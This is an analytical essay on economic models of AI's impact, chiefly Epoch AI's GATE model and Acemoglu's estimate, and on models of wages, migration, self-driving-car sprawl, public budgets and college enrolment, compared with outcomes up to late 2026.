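The NAFTA models and the exactly fitted model of New York predict change by multiplying existing flows of trade or commuters, so a flow that starts at zero stays at zero. Dingel and Tintelnot trace the method of exactly fitting commuting flows back to trade models. This method suits small changes to established patterns, but people most want structural models to predict new products and new commutes.

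The BART model and the travel-time version for New York avoid this limit because they describe an option by features such as minutes and fares, and modellers could estimate from existing journeys how people weigh those features. The method worked for people who drove or took a bus to a BART station. It failed for those who could have walked, because their choices depended on something that could not be learned from existing journeys. A model of AI would have the same advantage if a machine simply did a clerk's job at a lower price, but not if it did something nobody had yet paid for.

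The better results also came over short periods. The BART test covered roughly two years of operation, and the New York test covered two years of job growth. In that time most households stay in their homes, and few new buildings go up. Berlin is the exception, with good results over twenty years, but the modellers used hindsight to fill in what a forecaster would have had to guess. The effects of NAFTA built up over many years. Companies entered new markets and productivity changed during that time, but the models held both fixed.

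The successful cases involved few feedbacks. A commuter who switched to BART didn't make the train noticeably slower or the fare higher, so the modellers could simply add up individual choices. In New York, the modellers also supplied the number of new jobs, so the model only had to work out where the workers lived. When a road fills up, or a tariff changes wages across a country, each person's choice changes everyone else's options, and an error in one equation spreads to the others.

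These conditions come from a handful of cases, and economists probably retell their successes more often than their failures. The BART forecast, the best-known success among these cases, looks much less precise once the people it predicted would walk to the station are counted.

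## How do integrated models of AI and the economy work, and what have they got right so far?

Predicting who would ride BART involved almost no feedback, but models of AI and growth centre on it. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, investment buys computing power, computing power widens the range of tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu leaves out this loop and multiplies a few estimates together. With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, while Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

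### From investment to computing power

GATE runs in yearly steps from 2025 and counts computing power in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Write Q for the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S for the efficiency of the software, which starts at 1. Q × S is the *effective* computing power, since software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the operations. The two quantities change as follows:

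Q next year = 0.7 × Q + H × I
growth rate of S = θ × R^λ / S^φ

Here, I is the value of the new chips, H is the number of operations per year that one dollar of chips provides, and R is spending on software research. The factor of 0.7 accounts for the 30% of chips that fail or become obsolete each year. H grows by an equation of the same form as S, and growth in both slows as they approach assumed limits. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%.

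Better software improves every chip already in use, but better chip designs improve only newly bought chips. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub thought nobody had put this distinction into a growth model before and that leaving it out would be a serious mistake.

Chips also cost more the faster the world tries to install them, because factories take years to build. The formula for this *adjustment cost* is

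money needed = Q / (8 × H) × [(1 + 2 × H × I / Q)⁴ − 1]

Adding chips equal to 30% of the stock in a year, just enough to replace those that wear out, costs 2.3 times their list price. Adding 100% costs 10 times the list price, and adding 200% costs 39 times. For large expansions, installing twice as many chips in a year costs about 16 times as much. The formula for buildings and ordinary machines raises costs much less steeply, so adding 20% in a year costs only 10% extra.

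Epoch AI's documentation illustrates the gentler formula with an economy that invests an amount equal to its whole capital stock in one year, and puts the loss to adjustment costs at about 70%. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so the example seems to have swapped the share lost with the share kept.

### From computing power to output

Developers use some of the computing power to train AI models and the rest to run them. In GATE, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Letting a trained model work for longer on each problem counts as multiplying that run by up to 316. Write X for the result, and let X₀ be 3.6 × 10³⁰ operations. With the default settings,

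share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 15% × log₁₀(X / X₀)

once X passes X₀, and 10% before that. The largest training run at the start, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, gives an X of 1.6 × 10²⁸. Training runs therefore have to grow about 230-fold before AI can do anything new, and after that each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points.

GATE measures the supply of AI labour in "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person would. Harder tasks need more operations. At 2025 prices, the chips for one digital worker cost about 50 cents for a task 30% of the way up the difficulty scale, and about $1 million for the hardest. A task just beyond the reach of current training can need up to 100,000 times the minimum number of operations.

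Output then depends on labour, W, and on buildings and machines, K:

output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where A is a constant. W combines the labour on all tasks, and ρ is a parameter for how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. GATE requires ρ to be negative, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If digital workers were unlimited on every task AI could do, and K stayed fixed, output would rise by these multiples:

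| Share of tasks automated | Default (ρ = −0.65), displaced workers move to other tasks | Default, displaced workers can't move | Stronger bottlenecks (ρ = −5), displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6 |

In the default case, going from 30% to 38% automation in one year raises this ceiling by 22%. By the formula for tasks, that rise in automation takes only a 3.4-fold increase in X. So once training runs pass the threshold, growth of more than 20% a year requires only a few years of fast growth in computing power.

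An imaginary "social planner" divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. The program searches for the plan that gives a typical household the greatest satisfaction from consumption over 160 years, giving less weight to later years. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

### Where the parameters come from

The last column places each parameter on Simmonds's seven levels, from data analysed specially for the model (1) to professional judgement (7).

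| Parameter | Default | Basis | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity, θ | 0.192 for hardware, 0.031 for software | Set so that efficiency starts out growing by 27.5% and 70% a year, as published studies suggest | 3 |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | Set to reproduce the share of world output spent on computing | 3 |
| Exponent on capital | 0.35 | Published estimates | 4 |
| Household's aversion to uneven consumption | 1.45 | Drawn loosely from a review of 2,735 estimates | 4 |
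| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | Midpoint of a published range | 4 |
| Response to research spending, λ | 0.14 | A study of the chess program Stockfish, scaled down | 4 |
| Time to expand chip supply | 2 years | Construction times of 635 chip factories | 6 |
| Exponent in the chip cost formula | 4 | Should be steeper than for other capital | 7 |
| Operations needed to automate every task | 3 × 10³⁶ | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution | 7 |
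| Point at which new automation begins | 55% of the way back from full automation to today's training runs, on a log scale | Guesses about the next decade | 7 |

The parameters at the top of the table are well supported but matter less. According to Epoch's documentation, the most important parameters are the two on automation, at the bottom of the table, and the returns to hardware and software research. The plausible range for the number of operations needed to automate everything is 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 100 million.

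The returns to research, λ divided by φ, measure how many percentage points long-run efficiency growth rises for each extra point of growth in research spending. For software, the documentation gives 1.25, while the technical paper has a λ of 0.14 and a φ of 0.32, which gives 0.44. If research spending grew by 10% a year and no limits applied, software efficiency would eventually grow by 12.5% a year using the documentation's figure and 4.4% using the paper's. The gap seems to arise because the paper scaled λ down to allow for rising research costs but did not scale φ to match. For hardware, the returns are 5.2 in the documentation and 1.8 in the paper.

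In GATE, ρ measures how easily one task makes up for another, but the range of values used for it comes from published studies of how easily firms as a whole substitute capital for labour.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars

According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 in GATE's default run, about 24% of world output. Annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the paper's threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. The investment is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do most of that work, bringing the date forward by even a year would be worth a vast amount.

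Adjustment costs limit how much computing capacity this money buys. With the default starting stock of 10²⁸ operations a year, spending $25 trillion entirely on chips at list price would multiply the stock 2,500-fold, but under the cost formula it adds only about five times the existing stock. This still pushes training runs past the threshold within about a year, which is why growth takes off so early in the model run.

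Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch, call growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely". They describe three optional settings that make the model more cautious. One reduces the payoff from research to account for benefits that go to a company's competitors. Another gives investors a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three settings on, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. With only the first two on, the model's estimate of AI investment in 2025 falls from 24% of world output to about 15%.

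Potlogea and Ho conclude that people who are sure fast growth will or won't happen should be less confident. They also take the $25 trillion as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. I think the more natural reading is that the model is wrong about something that matters to investors. Its planner knows that every task will be automated, has no competitors or regulators, and can always find willing lenders. Potlogea and Ho list several possible errors of this kind themselves and say they can't identify the main one.

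They leave the cautious settings off by default because, they argue, adding bottlenecks until the output looks reasonable would force the model toward a desired answer. That is a fair objection to the kind of tuning city modellers practised for decades. But leaving out a known obstacle also affects the answer, so the default settings aren't neutral.

### Objections from both sides

In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that for the world to grow that fast, nearly every sector would have to, including mining ore by hand. They were more interested in the curve relating computing power to automated tasks, and found little justification for its shape. They also doubted that a single number could describe how every pair of tasks, such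 as trimming a hedge and driving a bus, combines in production. Fradkin gave the example of their own transcript, which software writes almost for free. Without the software they would probably have had no transcript, so automating the task saved hardly any labour.

Golub had a similar main concern, as he expected the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. Software that helps an experienced worker today may supervise or replace that worker later, and a fixed ρ can't represent this. He also thought the results might be fragile because GATE leaves out new tasks for people. He suggested studying taxes and subsidies, since companies ignore the benefits and dangers their research creates for others. He still recommended publishing the paper.

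The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions leaves out what people most need to know if AI does not take off quickly. A reader commented on the same post that GATE excludes Baumol effects by construction, which is only half right. GATE does capture one such effect, because ρ makes the remaining human tasks a bottleneck. But it has only one kind of product, so it can't show people spending a growing share of their income on things that stay expensive, such as childcare.

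Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite criticism, calling some of GATE's assumptions fatal because they amount to ignoring AI that outperforms people, such as by doing research faster or building chip factories in new ways. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the one he considers most likely. GATE also holds all productivity outside AI constant, so AI in the model never invents a better drug or a cheaper battery. Its developers left this out partly because including it often makes growth accelerate without limit, which their method can't handle.

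GATE's two groups of critics dispute different parts of the model, and both could be right, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that GATE is close to the truth.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that making one part of the economy more efficient raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. His calculation for the next ten years is

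productivity gain = 19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.7%

AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, and using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. It would cut labour costs on those profitable tasks by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of their total costs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with writers and customer support staff.

He then lowers the estimate to about 0.5%, because the experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and AI will save less on harder ones. Firms would also invest more as productivity rose, so output would grow by more than productivity. An MIT article, *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, gives his range for the gain in output as 1.1% to 1.6% of GDP over the decade.

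Acemoglu's estimate is lower than GATE's because he assumes that AI affects fewer tasks and changes each one less. Putting his 4.6% of tasks into GATE's formula, on top of the 10% already automated, raises the ceiling on output by 9%, about 13 times his productivity gain from the same tasks. His AI makes each task somewhat cheaper, whereas in GATE digital workers become so plentiful that those tasks stop limiting production, and displaced people add to the supply of labour elsewhere. The rest of the gap comes from the number of tasks, since Acemoglu stops at 4.6% and GATE continues to 100%.

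Acemoglu's formula also has no feedback. In it, investment doesn't improve AI's capabilities, and AI doesn't speed up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest problem with the paper, since the paper is titled as an account of the whole macroeconomy. The post argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make progress with computing-intensive methods. That estimate is speculative, as is Acemoglu's assumption that the effect is zero.

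Acemoglu has the advantage of taking all four of his numbers from studies, whereas GATE's most important numbers are guesses. But those studies measured the AI of a few years ago, and systems have improved a great deal since. His formula can account for this, and others have put new numbers into it.

### New numbers and new models

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to more occupations and uses newer evidence on cost savings. It projects a gain of 1.5% of GDP by 2035, so the updated inputs barely change the ten-year forecast.

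*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches a very different result with almost the same formula. It reports experiments on how much faster people completed consulting, data analysis and management tasks with more capable AI models, and extends the trend forward to get an average productivity boost of 175%. The calculation is then

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = 20%

which is 28 times Acemoglu's figure. A factor of 6.5 comes from the larger boost, and a factor of 4.3 from leaving out his 23%, which amounts to assuming that every task AI can affect is worth automating.

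The larger boost is also in the wrong units. Acemoglu's formula takes a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%. Using 64% gives a gain of 7%, and restoring the 23% lowers it to 1.7%. AI may well be improving quickly, as the experiments suggest, but most of the 20% gain comes from using the wrong units and leaving out the 23%.

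Several models from 2025 and 2026 keep GATE's loop but change part of it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of climate and the economy. It has one scenario in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which AI starts a new industrial revolution. The best share of output to invest in AI first falls, because AI speeds up research and ideas then become harder to find, and later rises as automation spreads to more tasks. GATE's planner instead spends enormous sums immediately. Whether a modeller thinks AI mainly makes discoveries or replaces workers therefore affects both how much investment is best and when.

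The most active dispute is about bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two 2026 papers. In one, the economist Charles Jones argues that "weak links" will prevent much of the acceleration expected from automation. In the other, innovations build on each other in a network, and growth can still become infinite in finite time if automation advances fast enough. In the table of output multiples above, automating 90% of tasks can raise output 45-fold under GATE's default value of ρ, but only sixfold at the end of its range where bottlenecks are strongest. No data on AI can yet show which value is closer to the truth.

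Calibration has not improved much in the newer work. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) takes typical parameter values from the literature rather than fitting them to any country, because it aims only at general insights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), on AI speeding up its own development, lists the data that such models need. Little information has come out since 2024 on the computing power used to train new models. Developers have also published little on how performance improves with reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward that has become a larger part of training. These gaps are making GATE's central curve harder to check.

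### Predictions and outcomes to late 2026

GATE's clearest testable prediction, that $25 trillion would be invested in AI in 2025, was wrong. Even the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to Stargate, a multi-year programme of data centres, is 2% of that. Epoch's documentation explains that the model calculates the best plan, which can differ greatly from what people do. That is a good reason not to use GATE to forecast investment, and its developers advise against reading the numbers literally.

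*GATE* got the direction right, though. The post that launched it in March 2025 described spending on chips and data centres rising long before AI produced much output, which many people already expected without a model. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (November 2026) expects the building of data centres to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, and calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

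GATE matches the data better on computing power than on spending. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. In GATE, with its default starting stock, $25 trillion buys only about four times as many chips in a year as the $200 billion that companies were spending in 2024. So the model is off by a factor of more than 50 on spending and less than 2 on chips. The closer match on chips isn't much of a success, because the model's steep cost formula shrinks any spending error when it converts money into chips, and the formula's exponent of 4 was a judgement.

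Another Epoch AI study, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), estimates how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. This capacity is the closest thing to a count of GATE's digital workers. It rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because of newer chips, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

The automation curve may be too slow at the start. If training runs have grown at the model's own starting rate, 2.5-fold a year from more chips and 1.7-fold a year from better software, they would be about 18 times larger after two years. New automation requires a 230-fold increase, so on that path AI would take on no new tasks until late 2028. Yet Golub remarked in his review that software engineers already felt they were competing with digital workers. If he was right, Greenblatt's complaint that the model is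 too cautious has some support early in the curve, even though the model's investment was far too high.

Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small partly because most of the money goes on imports. The 0.3% is not part of the 1.1% to 1.6% that Acemoglu estimates for the whole decade, because it comes from spending on construction and equipment, while Acemoglu's figure is the gain from AI making work cheaper. In GATE, every worker and machine is always in use, so spending on chips replaces other spending, and a construction boom can't raise output in the way Furman describes.

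A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). GATE assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it, so slow adoption counts against the model. The survey figure is harder to compare with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks over ten years, because it counts businesses, not tasks, and large firms do far more of the country's work than small ones. AI would already reach about 5% of tasks if those businesses used it for a fifth of their work, but only 0.5% if they used it for a fiftieth.

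Most of the predictions are about years that have not happened yet.

| Prediction | Source | When the data can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows 23% in 2027 | GATE, default settings | Early 2028 |
| Productivity 20% higher after ten years | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Around 2030 |
| GDP 1.1% to 1.6% higher after ten years | Acemoglu | Mid-2030s, and perhaps not then |
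| GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | Mid-2030s, and perhaps not then |
| Enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades | GATE | Mid-2040s |

GATE's forecast for 2027 will almost certainly be wrong, but the error won't reveal much about the rest of the model, because the forecast growth depended on investment that never took place. A productivity gain of 20% over ten years would nearly double the usual growth of about 2% a year, so a few years of statistics should confirm it or rule it out. Acemoglu's estimate is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, smaller than the routine revisions to productivity figures. Rapid growth could disprove his estimate by 2030, but slow growth would fit an effect of zero equally well.

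Interest rates allow an immediate test of these forecasts. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so lenders would demand high rates. With GATE's defaults, the annual rate that balances saving and borrowing is roughly 5% plus 1.45 times the growth of consumption per person. That gives a rate of about 8% if consumption grows by 2% a year, and 34% if it grows by 20%. Real rates are far below either figure, so the formula's level is unreliable, but a jump of 26 percentage points would be easy to see. Investors evidently don't expect growth like that in the near future. GATE's developers would like to add interest rates and wages to a later version, because prices that reflect expectations would let them check the model sooner.

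## Which second-order effects of AI can be simulated?

GATE has one representative household, and Acemoglu's calculation covers only national output, so neither can show who loses a job, which towns shrink or what happens to tax revenue. Economists have other models for those questions. These models are strongest on wages, because wages follow from the same equations as output and governments record them. They are weakest on family life, trust and politics, where nobody agrees on the equations.

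### Wages and changes of occupation

Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends mostly on how easily it replaces people. A common way to write production is

output = K^α × H^(1 − α)

where K is buildings and machines and H is the combined work of people and AI. Write σ for the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, which is high if AI can easily stand in for a person. If K and the number of workers don't change, the wage is proportional to H^(1/σ − α). It therefore rises as AI adds to H when σ is below 1/α, and falls when σ is above it. Suppose α is a third and AI doubles H, which raises output by 59%. Wages rise by 12% if σ is 2 and fall by 9% if σ is 5.

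*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model that links AI to wages and fertility, has the same threshold for σ of 1/α, which the paper places outside the range of existing estimates. Wages therefore rise in its calibrated version, but output rises faster, so labour's share of income falls. The estimates of σ are the weak point because they come from technologies that firms have already used, and software that does a whole job unaided could replace people more easily than any of them.

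An average also hides differences between workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates people whose tasks AI can do from everyone else. Once AI is cheap enough for firms to adopt, the ratio of other workers' pay to theirs grows by a factor of

1 / [1 − e × (1 − a)]

where e is AI's share of the replaceable work, and a is the share of the automation sector's income that goes to the replaceable workers it employs. If AI does half of the work and a is 20%, the ratio rises by 67%. The number of workers of each kind is fixed, so no claims handler in this model retrains as a nurse.

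When people can change groups, the results depend heavily on which way they go. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) has low-skill and high-skill workers, and automation alters their chances of moving between the two groups. Three runs use the same amount of automation and differ only in that assumption:

| Assumed effect of AI on workers | Share of workers who are high-skill | Output | Consumption |
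|---|---|---|---|
| Helps them move up | 69% | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| None | 50% | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| Pushes them down (the default) | 31% | 1.09 | 0.61 |

Output is 67% higher in the first run than in the last. The paper gives this sensitivity as its reason for offering scenarios instead of a prediction.

Call centres provide some early evidence about where workers go when an occupation shrinks. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of the workers who moved on went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually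 for less pay.

Those figures look most like the last row of the table. But Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* cites a McKinsey estimate that roughly half of customer service agents leave within about a year, so many of these moves would have happened without AI.

The decline was expected. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already projected that customer service employment would fall between 2024 and 2034, as Contact Center Pipeline (2025) reported. Value the Markets mentions forecasts that range from a loss of a few per cent to half of all call-centre jobs within a decade. The actual decline is about 2% a year, or 20% over ten years if the pace holds. This falls within the forecast range, but the range is so wide that almost any decline would. None of the wage models above distinguishes call centres from other work, so none predicted the decline.

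It is also hard to say how much of the decline AI caused. Revelio Labs found that call-centre headcount in middle-income countries tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes specific to call centres, such as customers switching to websites and apps, could still have contributed.

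The Philippines depends on this work more than most countries, yet The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. The industry includes IT services and back-office work, so it could grow while its call centres shrink. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that the industry could also be growing because AI makes it easier to trade work between countries that speak different languages. The same software could then remove jobs in Ohio and add them in Manila, and a model without both effects might wrongly predict whether jobs in the Philippines rise or fall.

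### Regions, migration and house prices

The most relevant model of how office technology affects different cities is about ordinary computers. A research highlight from the American Economic Association explains that computers cost about the same everywhere, but firms in expensive cities must pay clerks more to cover higher rents. Suppose that software to replace a clerk costs $50,000 a year. A New York firm that pays its clerks $70,000 would buy it, but a Tulsa firm that pays $45,000 wouldn't.

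In the model, workers choose a city and an occupation, and house prices adjust. Firms replace workers mainly in the occupations whose tasks technology can do most easily. Hedtrich, one of the researchers, expects AI to have stronger effects in expensive cities as well, but that would depend on its price. If the software cost $5,000, a firm in an expensive city and one in a cheaper city would both buy it, and the difference in rent would not affect their decisions.

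Most research on AI and places measures only *exposure*, a score for how much of the local work AI could affect. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, gives American metropolitan areas scores from about 40 to 60, with San Jose highest at 59. Brookings, a think tank, finds that well-paid, white-collar areas are the most exposed. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the city's most exposed neighbourhoods stayed clustered in the centre from 2018 to 2024.

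Indeed Hiring Lab points out that none of these scores forecasts job losses, because the effect on jobs depends on how quickly employers adopt AI and what they do with it. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists similar limits to its regional estimates. Its exposure measure is a prediction, not a record of what firms use, and its method only partly accounts for migration and commuting.

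According to Business Report's *Will AI take jobs away from Baton Rouge professionals?*, the economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy used what followed the decline of American manufacturing jobs in the 1980s to predict how language models might affect places. *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America* (Jayakumar, 2024) reproduces their abstract, which identifies highly educated coastal cities as the most affected and also covers migration, the demand for college and politics. The analogy may be a poor guide to migration because graduates move between cities more readily than factory workers. A shock to Boston would probably spread to other places faster than the shock to Detroit did.

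*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) measures AI's effects on employment and wages in 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, from 2010 to 2021. The data therefore mostly predate generative AI. Employment as a share of population fell by 1.25 percentage points more in zones at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI than in zones at the 25th, and wages fell by 3% more.

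This comparison can't show the national effect. If AI lowers employment by 1% in one town and raises it by 1% in another of the same size, the gap is two percentage points but total employment is unchanged. Huang therefore built a model in which regions trade with each other and firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which then does some tasks more cheaply. Huang calibrated the model's parameters to reproduce the measured regional gaps exactly, so that match doesn't test the model.

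If AI makes tasks 27% cheaper, the figure Acemoglu uses, one more adopting firm in every thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points and wages by 0.99%. If the savings are small enough, the same increase in adoption lowers the employment rate by up to 0.2 points and wages by up to 0.8%. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the size of the savings, which nobody has measured for the whole economy. With 27% savings, national output also rises by 5.45%, which is hard to believe because far more than one firm in a thousand already uses AI without a clear rise in productivity.

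Workers in Huang's model can't leave their region, so it can't represent a town that empties or a city where rents fall. *Homeownership and the Distributional Effects of Local Shocks* (Greaney, 2026) suggests how much this omission matters, though it doesn't model AI. It finds that a 1% rise in local productivity makes residents better off by 0.37% on average, but by only 0.03% when the model leaves out homeownership. Higher wages push up house prices, which cancels much of the gain for renters and adds to it for owners. By the same logic, if AI lowered wages in an expensive city, owners would lose both income and housing wealth, while falling rents would protect tenants.

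Nobody seems to have combined AI adoption, migration and homeownership in one model and checked it against actual events. The closest model is Delventhal and Parkhomenko's, which covers working from home.

### Self-driving cars and sprawl

City modellers have applied LUTI models directly to one AI technology, the self-driving car. Their most important assumption is the cost of travel time, meaning what people would pay to avoid a minute on the road. This cost may be lower for people who can sleep or work on the way.

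Suppose 1,000 households choose between a centre 20 minutes from work and a suburb 40 minutes away where the rent is $400 lower. With the same coefficients as in the two-zone example, half choose each zone. If self-driving cars halve the cost of a minute of travel, the suburb's share rises to 73% with unlimited housing. If nobody can build, the rent gap narrows to $200 instead.

Forecasts for real cities are much smaller, presumably because people have many other reasons for living where they do. Engelberg (2024), in *The value of scenario discovery in land-use modeling*, reviews these studies, and some of the results are:

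| City | What the modellers assumed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Travel time costs half as much | 4% fewer people in central areas, 3% more in outer suburbs |
| Austin | Travel time costs less, and more people share each car | 5.3% fewer people in the core, 5.6% more growth outside it |
| Atlanta | Time in the car is less unpleasant | Commutes 7% to 10% longer, though retired people may move closer in |
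| Munich | Travel time costs less, and parking is easier in the centre | Extra sprawl mostly offset by a more attractive centre |
| Santander | More road capacity, which new trips don't use up | Growth outside the city up by 2.1% |
| Santander | More road capacity, which new trips use up | Growth in the centre up by as much as 0.7% |

(The halved cost for Melbourne comes from *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019).)

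Most of the studies predict modest sprawl, but the two Santander rows show opposite results for the same city. The assumed cost of travel time is largely guesswork, and one simulation of Atlanta used values from 75% of today's cost down to zero. *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* describes a study in which working on long car journeys spread people out, while efficient door-to-door transport drew them into the urban core.

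The predicted effect of self-driving cars on the shape of a city also depends on how a model treats traffic. *Hypercongestion, autonomous vehicle, and urban spatial structure* (2023) models downtown streets so full that adding cars reduces the number that get through, and it finds the opposite effect from the one the standard model of congestion predicts. Studies agree more about miles driven. A review of 26 studies by researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington found that self-driving cars would increase miles driven by about 6% on average, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026).

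Engelberg found the earlier studies hard to compare because they used different models, cities and variables, and none covered more than six scenarios. His alternative, *scenario discovery*, has four steps.

1. Draw a large number of combinations of the uncertain inputs, spread evenly over their ranges.
2. Run the model for each combination, once with every policy.
3. Calculate each policy's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy under that combination. If the best policy puts 14% of new homes near stations and another puts 10% there, the second has a regret of 4 points.
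4. Have a program search for the conditions in which a policy's regret tends to be high.

When applied to self-driving cars, this approach showed that building around public transport can limit sprawl and lower housing costs, and that some existing policies may become less effective if people accept longer commutes. This is a better way to use a model whose inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses matter. But as with the 81 runs of UrbanSim, an error in the shared equations would affect every scenario. Nobody can test any of the forecasts until self-driving cars are common, although modellers could already measure how much robotaxi passengers mind the time they spend travelling.

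### Public budgets and inequality

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which private firms and a public sector that provides services directly pay the same wage. In most versions, automation advances at least as fast in the firms as in the public sector. When automation raises private pay, the government has to match it to keep its teachers and nurses, even if each of them does no more work than before.

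Automation also shifts income from wages to capital, which most governments tax differently. Suppose a country has wages of $60 billion, taxed at 30%, and profits of $40 billion, taxed at 15%, so the government collects $24 billion. AI then raises wages to $63 billion and profits to $57 billion. Revenue rises 14%, to $27.5 billion, while the economy grows 20%. The government can easily afford to raise its staff's pay by 5%, in line with wages, but it will struggle if voters expect services to grow as fast as the economy.

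The model assumes that everyone who wants work finds it, and treats displacement as tasks moving to machines while the number of people in work stays the same. It therefore leaves out the cost of supporting people who are out of work, which many governments would worry about first. It is also static, so it can't show a few bad years between one state of the economy and the next.

Work on who receives the gains is more abstract. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) studies the rents that owners collect on things that stay scarce, such as housing, when automation makes other goods cheap. It uses no outside data, so its numerical results illustrate the theory but don't test it. The paper warns that applying the model without measuring market power, needs or historical disadvantage could make harmful policies seem legitimate.

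### Degrees, families and politics

In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to preliminary figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center (*Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Total enrolment rose by 0.2%, and enrolment in health courses at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%.

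The decline in computing enrolment had already begun a year earlier, when the National Student Clearinghouse recorded falls of 3.6% to 14.0%, depending on the type of programme. A Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that the reasons included AI and a drop in international students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions affordability and limits on federal loans to graduate students.

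These other causes explain the graduate figures better than the undergraduate ones. Few international students attend two-year colleges, yet computing fell there by about as much as anywhere, and a lack of money would have hurt health courses too. That leaves AI and the ordinary cycle of supply and demand. Students choose a subject based on today's jobs but graduate years later, so a boom can attract too many of them and lead to a bust. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes such a boom before the fall. Many students who avoid computing because of AI would give the job market as their reason, so it would be hard to separate the two even with a survey.

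None of the economic models above includes students' choice of subject, so none predicted this. Abrahams and Levy considered demand for college as a whole, which does not capture students moving from computing to health.

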